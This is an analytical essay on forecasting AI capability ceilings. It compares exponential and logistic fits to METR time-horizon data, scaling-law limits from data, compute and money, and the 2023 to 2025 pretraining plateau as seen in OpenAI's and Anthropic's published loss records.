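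They also suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, since early estimates tend to be too low. Following the forecaster Theodore Modis, they suggest fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling. Neither rule is safe in every case. If growth meets strong resistance early and little later, they advise treating the estimate as an upper bound.

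Wagenvoort's first remedy uses simulation to correct the bias. The forecaster estimates the growth rate and noise from the real data, then simulates many curves with the same growth rate and noise but a known ceiling. Fitting these curves at the same stage of growth shows how far the ceiling estimates typically fall short. If they average 0.4 of the true ceiling, the forecaster divides the original estimate by 0.4. In simulations where growth had reached 5% of the ceiling, this brought the median estimate close to the true value, and the middle half of estimates fell between about 0.6 and 1.25 times that value.

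But the forecaster has to know what kind of noise the data contain, and the correction works less well when the data are very noisy. Wagenvoort's solar data had about five times as much noise as the main simulations, and the electric-car data covered only 15 years. The thesis presents its forecasts for both as demonstrations of the method.

Wagenvoort's other remedy is to learn from previous technologies. The thesis compiles 120 historical growth records and uses their common features to produce a range of forecasts for a new technology. In tests on past data, the ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should, but they can be very wide. The median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, and the 90% interval runs from 13 to 470. Forecasters of AI capability would need a similar collection of performance records, since adoption and performance may not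 flatten in the same way.

The growth equation can be used to put a lower bound on the ceiling without fitting it. If growth has slowed by no more than 20%, then y/K is at most 0.2, and the ceiling is at least five times the present level. This assumes logistic slowing and a constant r. If developers are spending more each year, r may be rising, and growth can look steady while the approach nears its ceiling.

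Forecasters can also wait until an approach passes its inflection point, when the data contain much more information about the ceiling. A logistic curve still takes about 3.2 doubling times to get from 50% of its ceiling to 90%. That gives 22 months of warning if time horizons double every seven months, but less than a year at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Even then, forecasters must assume that the second half of the curve mirrors the first. Sandberg and colleagues drew several curves that were identical up to the inflection point and then levelled off at different heights.

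### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania applied the method to AI in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, posted in February 2026. They used METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had considered a sigmoid in its original paper and concluded that any inflection point was far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to the horizons, measured in minutes, and estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted their paper.

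That date implies that AI models would level off at tasks that take a person about 200 minutes. METR's estimates on either side of it were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. If the curve was at about 100 minutes at its inflection point, its ceiling would be twice that.

Ge and colleagues consider a different model more realistic. It multiplies a contribution from the base model by one from reasoning, and each follows its own logistic curve. They prove that a product of such curves can look exponential until the last of them flattens. Their fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

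There is little evidence for these dates. At most seven of the 15 models had reasoning training, and all of them came out before the date when the reasoning curve was supposed to start slowing. The list contains no non-reasoning model released after 22 October 2024, except perhaps Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended reasoning. The inflection point for base models falls a month after that date, so it depends heavily on the assumption that the two contributions multiply.

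The inflection points for the single curve and for reasoning also fall within seven months of the last model in the data, which cover almost seven years. As Sandberg and colleagues' simulation showed, a logistic fit would tend to put them there even if the true dates were years away.

### Why the sigmoid seemed to fit so well

The single sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the two numbers are not comparable. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the time horizons, which keeps percentage errors small. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons in minutes and then scored both curves on squared error in minutes, which only the sigmoid was fitted to minimise.

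The choice of scale matters because the horizons differ so much in size. A 20% error is 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 173 minutes, but only about one minute for the original GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. These errors count equally on METR's logarithmic scale, but when errors are measured in minutes and squared, the first counts about a thousand times as much. An error of 71 minutes on one model would then account for the exponential's entire score, while the sigmoid could predict a horizon of zero for GPT-2 with almost no effect on its score, because the real figure was only seconds.

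Fitting the horizon in minutes also raises the problem Wagenvoort found. METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, but ordinary least squares in raw units assumes they are the same size everywhere. In the thesis, this mismatch produced the ceiling estimates that ranged from a fifth of the true value to 20 times it.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and also that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, which favours curves with more adjustable parameters. The scores support few conclusions, since the two-part model, which they consider more realistic, has an error of 204, far worse than the simple sigmoid's.

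A fairer test hides the later data from each curve and scores its predictions. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 for eight kinds of curve and four measures of capability, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date, checked the predictions mainly against the next six months of releases, then repeated this with later dates. That is a good way to choose between forecasts, but none of the eight curves could flatten, so the exercise didn't test a sigmoid. The slowest-growing curve was a straight line, which for time horizons means steady exponential growth.

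### What the next models did

There was already some evidence against the single sigmoid, which has a ceiling of about 200 minutes, when Ge and colleagues posted it. In December 2025, METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models in their paper. That estimate is well above the ceiling, although its 95% interval, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, includes the ceiling.

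The next leading model gave much clearer evidence that the fitted ceiling was too low. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. Its horizon of about 12 hours was more than three times the fitted ceiling, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above it. METR measured Opus 4.6 on the new tasks, which had raised some estimates. But raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as the new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate, would bring it to about 5.2 hours, still slightly below the bottom of the interval. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

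The two-part model lasted longer because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then level off. At METR's original pace, doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, the time horizon would have reached about five hours by that date. Reasoning would then have been at about half its maximum, so it could add at most one more doubling. The model's ceiling should therefore be around ten hours, or somewhat higher if base models could still improve. Opus 4.6 probably passed that level in February, and Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November, though on different tasks.

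Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, gives the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Second place goes to repeated official forecasts that solar power installations would level off, and third to United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. He concludes that a trend need not bend just when someone happens to be analysing the data.

### What can be said for the paper

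Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. Alexander treats their curve as a prediction, but they wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". They called continued exponential growth plausible and said that data alone could not rule out either view. They also asked people to check which model had done better as new results came in, and their own curves failed that check.

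Elsewhere the paper makes much stronger claims. It says that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, and it concludes that progress is "plateauing or possibly linear". The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, repeats the modest statement of its aim but is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, so it is understandable that readers took it for a forecast.

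The claim about fragility has held up better than the curves. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to the growth of ability: a straight line, two curves that can accelerate and one that levels off. All four matched the existing record about equally well. The straight line reached a time horizon of one month in September 2028 on average, and one of the accelerating curves reached it in November 2027. The curve that levels off almost never reached one month. When fitted with a model that allowed growth to speed up or slow down, the data gave some support to speeding up.

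METR's exponential was also wrong, because it rose too slowly. Cotra calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Public models had passed that by November, if the old and new tasks are comparable. Ge and colleagues therefore seem to have been right that the exponential forecasts were fragile, but wrong about the direction of the error.

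METR says it does not use a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings when only the left side of the curve is available. *Sigmoids behaving badly* makes a similar argument. This sensitivity to the data is a good reason not to believe a fitted ceiling. It is also a reason not to treat a good exponential fit as evidence that the ceiling is far away, since an approach whose growth slows only near its ceiling would have produced the same data so far.

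In an exchange on the blog post *All exponentials are eventually S-curves*, its author complains that people who publish exponential models leave out half of the process without acknowledging it. A reader replies that forecasters who try to include the other half tend to be just as wrong.

Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will stop short of some level. If they don't accept Lindy's law as the default, they need a model of the drivers of progress, such as data centres and algorithms. Ge and colleagues largely agree that such a model is needed. In their two-part model, continued growth depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they say we can judge whether to expect one only from knowledge of the field.

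## Deriving a ceiling from its causes

People can also derive a ceiling directly from knowledge of the field, as they can for propellers, which lose efficiency when their tips near the speed of sound. If AI researchers could calculate a limit for pretraining or reasoning training, premise 2 would hold without any curve fitting. They have a formula for pretraining loss, and plenty of evidence about chips, text and money. But people use the word "ceiling" for at least three things, and often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

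### Limits, shortages and decisions to stop

A *built-in limit* is a property of the approach itself, so performance stops improving no matter how many resources developers add. For language models, it might be a kind of task that they can't learn from text or rewards at any scale. In an *input shortage*, more chips, electricity, data or money would still improve performance, but developers can't increase the supply as fast as before. Even when more inputs are available and would help, developers may *decide to stop paying* because the gain isn't worth the price. Airlines made the same decision about supersonic flight after Concorde.

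All of these flatten a chart of performance against time. They look different when the horizontal axis is computing power:

| | Performance against time | Performance against computing power | Price of chips and electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in limit | Flattens | Flattens, although new models keep using more | No clear sign |
| Input shortage | Flattens | Stays on the old line, but each new model is only a little further along it | High or rising |
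| Decision to stop paying | Flattens, perhaps suddenly | Stays on the old line until the new models stop coming | Falling |

Better algorithms complicate the middle column because they get more performance from the same computing power. This lifts newer models above the old line and could hide a built-in limit for a while.

According to the envelope argument, further progress needs a successor to the current approach. Only a limit built into the approach supports that conclusion. A chip shortage would probably also stall a successor that needs the same chips. If progress stops because developers stop paying for it, the current approach could start improving again once prices fall.

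### The scaling law and its floor

The simplest form of the scaling law for pretraining is

L = E + A / C^a

L is the pretraining loss and C is the computing power used to train the model. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A / C^a is the gap between the model's loss and the floor. The exponent a sets how quickly that gap closes as C grows. If C is measured in multiples of a starting budget, A is the gap at that budget.

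Suppose E is 1.5, A is 0.5 and a is 0.15 (these values are invented). The last column converts the loss into the typical probability, measured as a geometric mean, that the model gives to the correct next word.

| Computing power | Gap above the floor | Loss | Probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 13.5% |
| 10 | 0.354 | 1.854 | 15.7% |
| 100 | 0.251 | 1.751 | 17.4% |
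| 1,000 | 0.177 | 1.677 | 18.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.126 | 1.626 | 19.7% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.500 | 22.3% |

Every tenfold rise in computing power closes 29% of the remaining gap, so the first lowers the loss by 0.146 and the fourth by only 0.052. Halving the gap takes about a hundred times as much computing power. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), reports that the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that pace, a tenfold rise, or one row of the table, takes about 20 months.

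The returns diminish from the start, and the curve has no inflection point. If each tenfold rise brings a smaller gain than the last, that shows only that the formula still holds. It would be a sign of trouble if the gap stopped shrinking by the usual percentage. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down.

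The floor comes from the unpredictability of text, but researchers can't derive it from that cause because they can't calculate how unpredictable text is. They instead estimate E by fitting the formula to trained models, and again different values can fit almost equally well. In the example, a floor of 1.4 with A at 0.6 and a at 0.112 gives losses within 0.01 of those in the first four rows. Developers can measure loss much more precisely than a time horizon, so they might be able to tell the two curves apart, but they would still have to assume that the formula holds far beyond their largest model.

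Even if we knew the floor exactly, we could infer little from it about what a model can do. On text that records coin tosses, the best possible predictor has a loss of 0.69 per toss because the coin is random, whatever else the predictor can do. In text that lists large numbers followed by their prime factors, the factors add almost nothing to the floor, because each number determines them. But a model could reach the floor on that text only by factoring large numbers as it read. The people who compiled the list couldn't do that, and didn't need to, because they could multiply the primes together first. A model at the floor would therefore be far more capable than the people who wrote its training text.

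Real models may stop improving well before that, and the formula can't show where, because some of the most important gains barely change average loss. Suppose one word in 10,000 is a decisive step in a proof, and a new model raises the probability of the right word from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by 0.00045, less than a hundredth of the drop from the last tenfold rise in the table. But if a proof needs ten such steps, the chance of getting them all right rises from one in 10²⁰ to 35%.

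Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Test settings varied between models, so small differences may mean little, but it is hard to explain why o3 outscored GPT-4.5 if loss determines capability. The current approach as a whole would therefore be near its ceiling only if reinforcement learning were also near its limit.

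### The case for a near ceiling

The most prominent recent statement of the case comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. Its November 2026 report credits the main advances of the past five years to scaling, which means building models with ever more computing power and data. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the panel's first takeaway, that scaling is running into constraints on both. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the reasons as a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of computing power for the leading models.

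The panel expects AI to keep improving despite these limits on inputs, with smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason driving the next phase. It also says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. In envelope terms, AI100 is predicting a change of approach. Anyone who uses these limits to argue that a ceiling is near also has to argue that reasoning won't produce much more progress.

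The shortage of text is the simplest part of that case. The computing power needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text. If developers increase both equally, a hundredfold rise in computing power requires ten times as much text, and the amount people write doesn't grow tenfold every few years. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on Stanford's annual AI Index, cites projections that high-quality human text could run out between 2026 and 2032, and calls this a possible "structural ceiling". That name fits if the approach is defined as pretraining on human writing, but if the definition includes pretraining on any useful data, running out of human text is only a shortage.

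Money is harder to replace than text. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, while better chips have raised computing power per dollar about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, annual investment would be nearly a hundred times larger in five years. If investment levelled off, the next tenfold rise in computing power would take almost six years of chip improvements. Constantin quotes the AI100 panel's judgement that "AI is not yet paying its way", and reports that in November American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Growth in computing power could therefore slow because investors lose patience or developers run out of places to build, even if the scaling law still holds.

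Developers have turned to reasoning training partly to escape these constraints, but it may take a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out an argument by Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, that starts from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. The charts show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% when o1 used a hundred times as much computing power to answer the questions, but only from about 33% to 66% when OpenAI used a hundred times as much for reinforcement learning.

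A hundredfold increase in answering time moved the model's odds of success from 4 to 1 against to 4 to 1 in favor, a sixteenfold improvement. A hundredfold increase in training moved them from 2 to 1 against to 2 to 1 in favor, a fourfold improvement. Gaining the other factor of four would take another hundredfold increase in training, so training has to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in answering time. Ord found broadly similar returns in the steps from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5.

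He also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Developers pay for those outputs every time someone uses the model, whereas they can spread the cost of training over all their users. If he is right, further progress on hard tasks will come with a recurring cost.

Some forecasters add that much of the gain from reasoning training can come only once. Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning and 99% on pretraining. It can quickly raise the share for reinforcement learning to 50%, a fiftyfold increase, without a larger budget. After that, the share can at most double. Another fiftyfold increase has to come mostly from growth in the whole budget, which takes nearly three years if computing power grows fourfold a year. On this view, progress after o1 was rapid because developers were making this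 one-time increase, and people who extended the trend wrongly assumed that the pace would last.

These arguments are stronger together than separately. A developer short of text can turn to reinforcement learning, but its returns are poor and it soon becomes hard to scale up further. The developer can then let models think for longer, but this costs more with every additional user.

A budget share can't exceed 100%, so its growth must end, but this arithmetic doesn't show when that will happen or how much capability the growth adds. On this argument, time horizons should have started to grow more slowly once developers had finished catching up, but in November Kinniment and colleagues still found them doubling about every 3.6 months. The argument could still be right, because a faster fall in pretraining loss during 2026 could have offset weaker gains from reasoning.

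### What better algorithms change

Improved algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing power. In the scaling law, this amounts to replacing C with gC, where g measures algorithmic efficiency:

L = E + A / (gC)^a

Tripling g has the same effect as tripling the computing power. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three each year, and that estimates for modern language models reach as high as six. They attribute most of these gains to many small improvements, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

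Multiplying the three rates, 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, gives growth in *effective* computing power of about 11-fold a year, rounded down to ten. At that rate, a developer would move down one row of the scaling table each year. If investment stopped growing, effective computing power would still grow 4.5-fold a year, and each row would take about 18 months. On those figures, the end of the investment boom would slow progress by a little over a third.

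Better algorithms are therefore a strong reason to doubt that a shortage of chips or money will stop progress soon, but a weaker reason to doubt a built-in limit, because a larger g closes the gap above the floor faster without moving the floor.

The reply also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if computing power stopped growing. They may not, because some innovations help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. If training runs had stayed small, that innovation would have contributed little. Davidson thinks the effect on estimates of algorithmic progress is probably small, because AI companies likely measure their progress every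 few months, and the scale of their training doesn't change much in that time.

Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

In this model, doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling the labour alone raises it by only 46%. To double the rate with a fixed stock of chips, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. That labour can include AI systems, so this isn't impossible, but a lasting shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as training.

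### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures directly relevant to the dispute. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. He also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing power the company uses for training, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

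*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But the figure applies to "most" models, and another participant points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

If a company can advance the frontier this way, the size of its training runs is a poor guide to how close it is to a ceiling. That undermines the simplest argument from scaling limits, that better models require bigger runs and bigger runs are becoming unaffordable. It also fits one part of AI100's forecast, that smarter algorithms would matter more.

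It doesn't show that computing power has become unimportant. A final training run is only one use of a company's chips, and Anthropic may have needed many experiments to find the methods that made its final runs so efficient. McCandlish stressed that computing power remains an important foundation of AI research. He also said Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so the figure might not apply to them.

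### New data and cheaper reasoning

Developers can respond to a shortage of human text by having models produce data. Reinforcement learning can teach a model something new from its own output, which some worry is impossible, when something outside the model checks the result. If a model attempts a programming problem a thousand times and a computer runs each attempt, the successful ones carry information that the model didn't reliably have before. Genewein and colleagues think that this kind of interaction, in simulations and in the real world, might overcome the shortage fairly smoothly.

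The evidence for pretraining itself is more modest. BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford's latest edition, reports that data aren't about to run short and that synthetic data can't yet replace real data in pretraining, although mixing the two can speed up training five- to tenfold. Developers get more from existing text by removing duplicates and choosing the best of it. These methods extend the supply considerably, but they help most in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, so a shortage could still slow progress in work that depends on judgement.

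Epoch AI replies that Ord's estimate of 10,000 rests on very little data. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its charts, and the slopes come from a handful of points. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In one study of reinforcement learning that Epoch AI cites, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though in much smaller training runs than OpenAI's. Doubling the slope would close the whole gap Ord describes, because a hundredfold increase in training would then achieve as much as a hundredfold increase in answering time.

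The cost of longer outputs also falls quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini produced 43 million tokens (words or word fragments) to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. It warns that this could be partly an illusion, since small models that learn from larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

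A falling cost for old tasks doesn't prove that new ones will be affordable. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizons. If it does, each hour of human work that AI can replace is getting more expensive at the frontier, and at some point people will stop paying for longer horizons. If costs double more slowly, each hour is getting cheaper and there is little pressure to stop.

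The replies are more convincing against a fixed date for the ceiling than against its existence. Genewein and colleagues think effective computing power could grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade, but that AI progress under the current approach might equally reach its "natural" limits by then.

### Ceilings far above the level of interest

For some purposes, a ceiling would hardly matter even if AI reached it today. Genewein and colleagues expect better hardware and algorithms alone to cut the computing cost of a fixed task fourfold a year. At that rate, they calculate, work that now costs $1 billion would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A company that wants to automate tasks AI can already do at great expense needs lower costs, which a ceiling on capability need not prevent.

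Other purposes require more capable models, so the height of the ceiling matters. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) models AI that speeds up AI research. He accepts that capability may have an upper limit and that explosive growth would probably turn out to be the early part of an S-curve. But the curve might not flatten until it is "many orders of magnitude above its starting point", so a model without a ceiling could be accurate over a very large range of capabilities, even if it applied for only a short time.

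Under the logistic equation, a distant ceiling has little effect on a forecast. Suppose the best models have a time horizon of 27 hours, which would double every 3.6 months without a ceiling, and we want to forecast when it will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Ceiling (hours) | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 10.3 months |
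| 200 | 18 months |
| 100 | Never |

Lowering the ceiling from 10,000 hours to 1,000 delays month-long tasks by less than a month, but lowering it from 200 to 100 rules them out. A ceiling of 1,000 hours would, however, rule out year-long tasks, which take about 2,000 hours.

Ord's observation shows that a ceiling can be too distant to matter, but it gives no reason to think that AI's ceiling is distant. The arguments for a near ceiling concern quantities of text, dollars and operations, which nobody can reliably convert into hours of work. They can therefore make a slowdown seem more likely, but they don't show that it would come before AI can complete a month-long task.

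## The pretraining plateau of 2023 to 2025 and its end

In late 2024 some well-informed people began to say that pretraining had stopped yielding improvements. Two years later OpenAI published its own measurements from that period, and Anthropic followed twelve days later. No other claim about a ceiling in AI can be checked against records this good. The claim was fairly accurate about OpenAI's models but wrong about pretraining as an approach.

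### What people said at the time

On 9 November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better than GPT-4 at tasks such as coding. In a Reuters article two days later, Ilya Sutskever said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His opinion carried weight because he had co-founded OpenAI, served as its chief scientist and championed scaling before most of the field believed in it. Bloomberg then reported disappointing results at Google and delays at Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that "there is no wall".

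Sutskever gave his reasons that December at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He told the audience that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing and the supply of text does not. He said there is only one internet and compared it to a fossil fuel. He guessed that agents, synthetic data and more computing power used when a model answers would come next.

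OpenAI released Orion, then its largest model, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o and 15 times as much per output token, but its much cheaper reasoning models were better at mathematics. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that July, which convinced many people that pretraining had plateaued.

A few disagreed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, recalls arguing throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving and had merely become boring because reasoning training got most of the attention. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, attributed the jump in performance partly to better pretraining and said there were "no walls in sight".

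Outsiders could not judge between them because the companies kept their loss figures secret. The reports also conflated the claim that recent training runs were disappointing, which insiders could observe, with a claim about what pretraining would achieve if people kept improving it, which nobody could observe.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He wanted developers to adopt loss as a basis for shared safety limits. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main numbers. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability of the correct next token.

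| Model or range | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing new mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little improvement from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in February 2026.

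Meanwhile, the models became far more capable, mostly through reasoning training, which barely changes loss. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 in April 2025 to 155 in December, during the flattest part of the loss record.

GPT-4.5, codenamed Orion, is an important exception to the plateau. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. So when commentators were treating Orion as proof that pretraining had failed, OpenAI already had a base model at a level its regular products would reach only in 2026. More computing power had lowered the loss, as the scaling law predicts, but too few people would pay for the resulting product. OpenAI's decision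 to stop spending on it is therefore little evidence of a built-in limit.

Excluding an unreleased internal model, Cotra and Denain summarise the record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and Techkoll reports a range from about four to ten.

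Suppose someone had trusted the first line and asked when OpenAI would get from GPT-4's loss to 0.76:

(0.91 − 0.76) / 0.022 ≈ 6.8 years.

That puts the date at the beginning of 2030, counting from GPT-4's release. OpenAI got there by November 2026, about three years early. The second line covers the same distance in less than a year.

Even the first line overstates progress during the plateau. It falls by about 0.07 in total from GPT-3.5's release to February 2026, less than the drop of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, so much of its slope comes from that early step. A forecaster who began with GPT-4 would probably have drawn a flatter line, and a curve fitted at the end of 2025 would have levelled off at around 0.9. Over the next eleven months, OpenAI lowered its loss by almost twice as much as in the previous three years.

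The same step makes 2026 look less extraordinary. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out less than four months apart, so measured by release dates, the loss fell faster between them than it has since February 2026. Those dates are misleading, though, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the next months testing it.

The floor for this sample of code is still unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among four weaknesses that Pachocki himself names in the measure. Results from 2026 established that the floor is below 0.76.

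### Anthropic's record

Kaplan answered on 4 December 2026 with Anthropic's own loss curve, which does not show the same plateau. According to METR's reading of the two charts, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The decline in Anthropic's loss also seems to have sped up during 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic had no slump to recover from. Anthropic did have shorter pauses, such as the one across Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, as one would expect if a company kept retraining similar base models.

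The charts can't be used to tell which company is ahead, because they rest on different test texts and the companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 900 units. The loss per token is 0.90 for a model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and 0.75 for one that splits it into 1,200.

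A built-in limit on pretraining should stop every company that uses similar methods, so Anthropic's steady improvement is evidence against such a limit. Someone who believed in the limit could have replied that Anthropic was behind and still climbing towards the level where OpenAI had stalled. OpenAI's own results in 2026 refuted that explanation, which the curves up to 2025 could not do because their scales were not comparable.

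### Why the loss fell so fast in 2026

Under the scaling law, steady growth in computing power should make loss fall more and more slowly, so a sudden steepening needs an explanation, and people have offered several.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, thinks the story is mostly OpenAI's own. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then came a base model known as Spud, in about March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later by gw's reckoning, and the largest training runs usually take three or four months, so there was time for one or more further increases in scale. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and put idle capacity to use. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but calls it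 the hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the 2026 rate is a poor guide to 2027. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averaged about 0.04 a year between GPT-4's release and November 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would need about 20 months to go from 0.76 to the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities, compared with a little over five months at the 2026 rate.

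gw's account includes a jump in computing power, which could be nearly the whole explanation, depending on the unknown floor. With the exponent of 0.15 from the invented scaling law above, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 21 times as much computing power if the floor is 0.5, about 80 times if it is 0.6, and more than 4,000 times if it is 0.7. The largest training runs usually grow fourfold a year, which is more than a hundredfold in three and a half years. If the floor is low enough, ordinary growth in computing power could therefore have produced the whole improvement, but it wouldn't explain why the improvement came in one year instead of four.

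One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that the team tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that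 much of it had several plausible interpretations.

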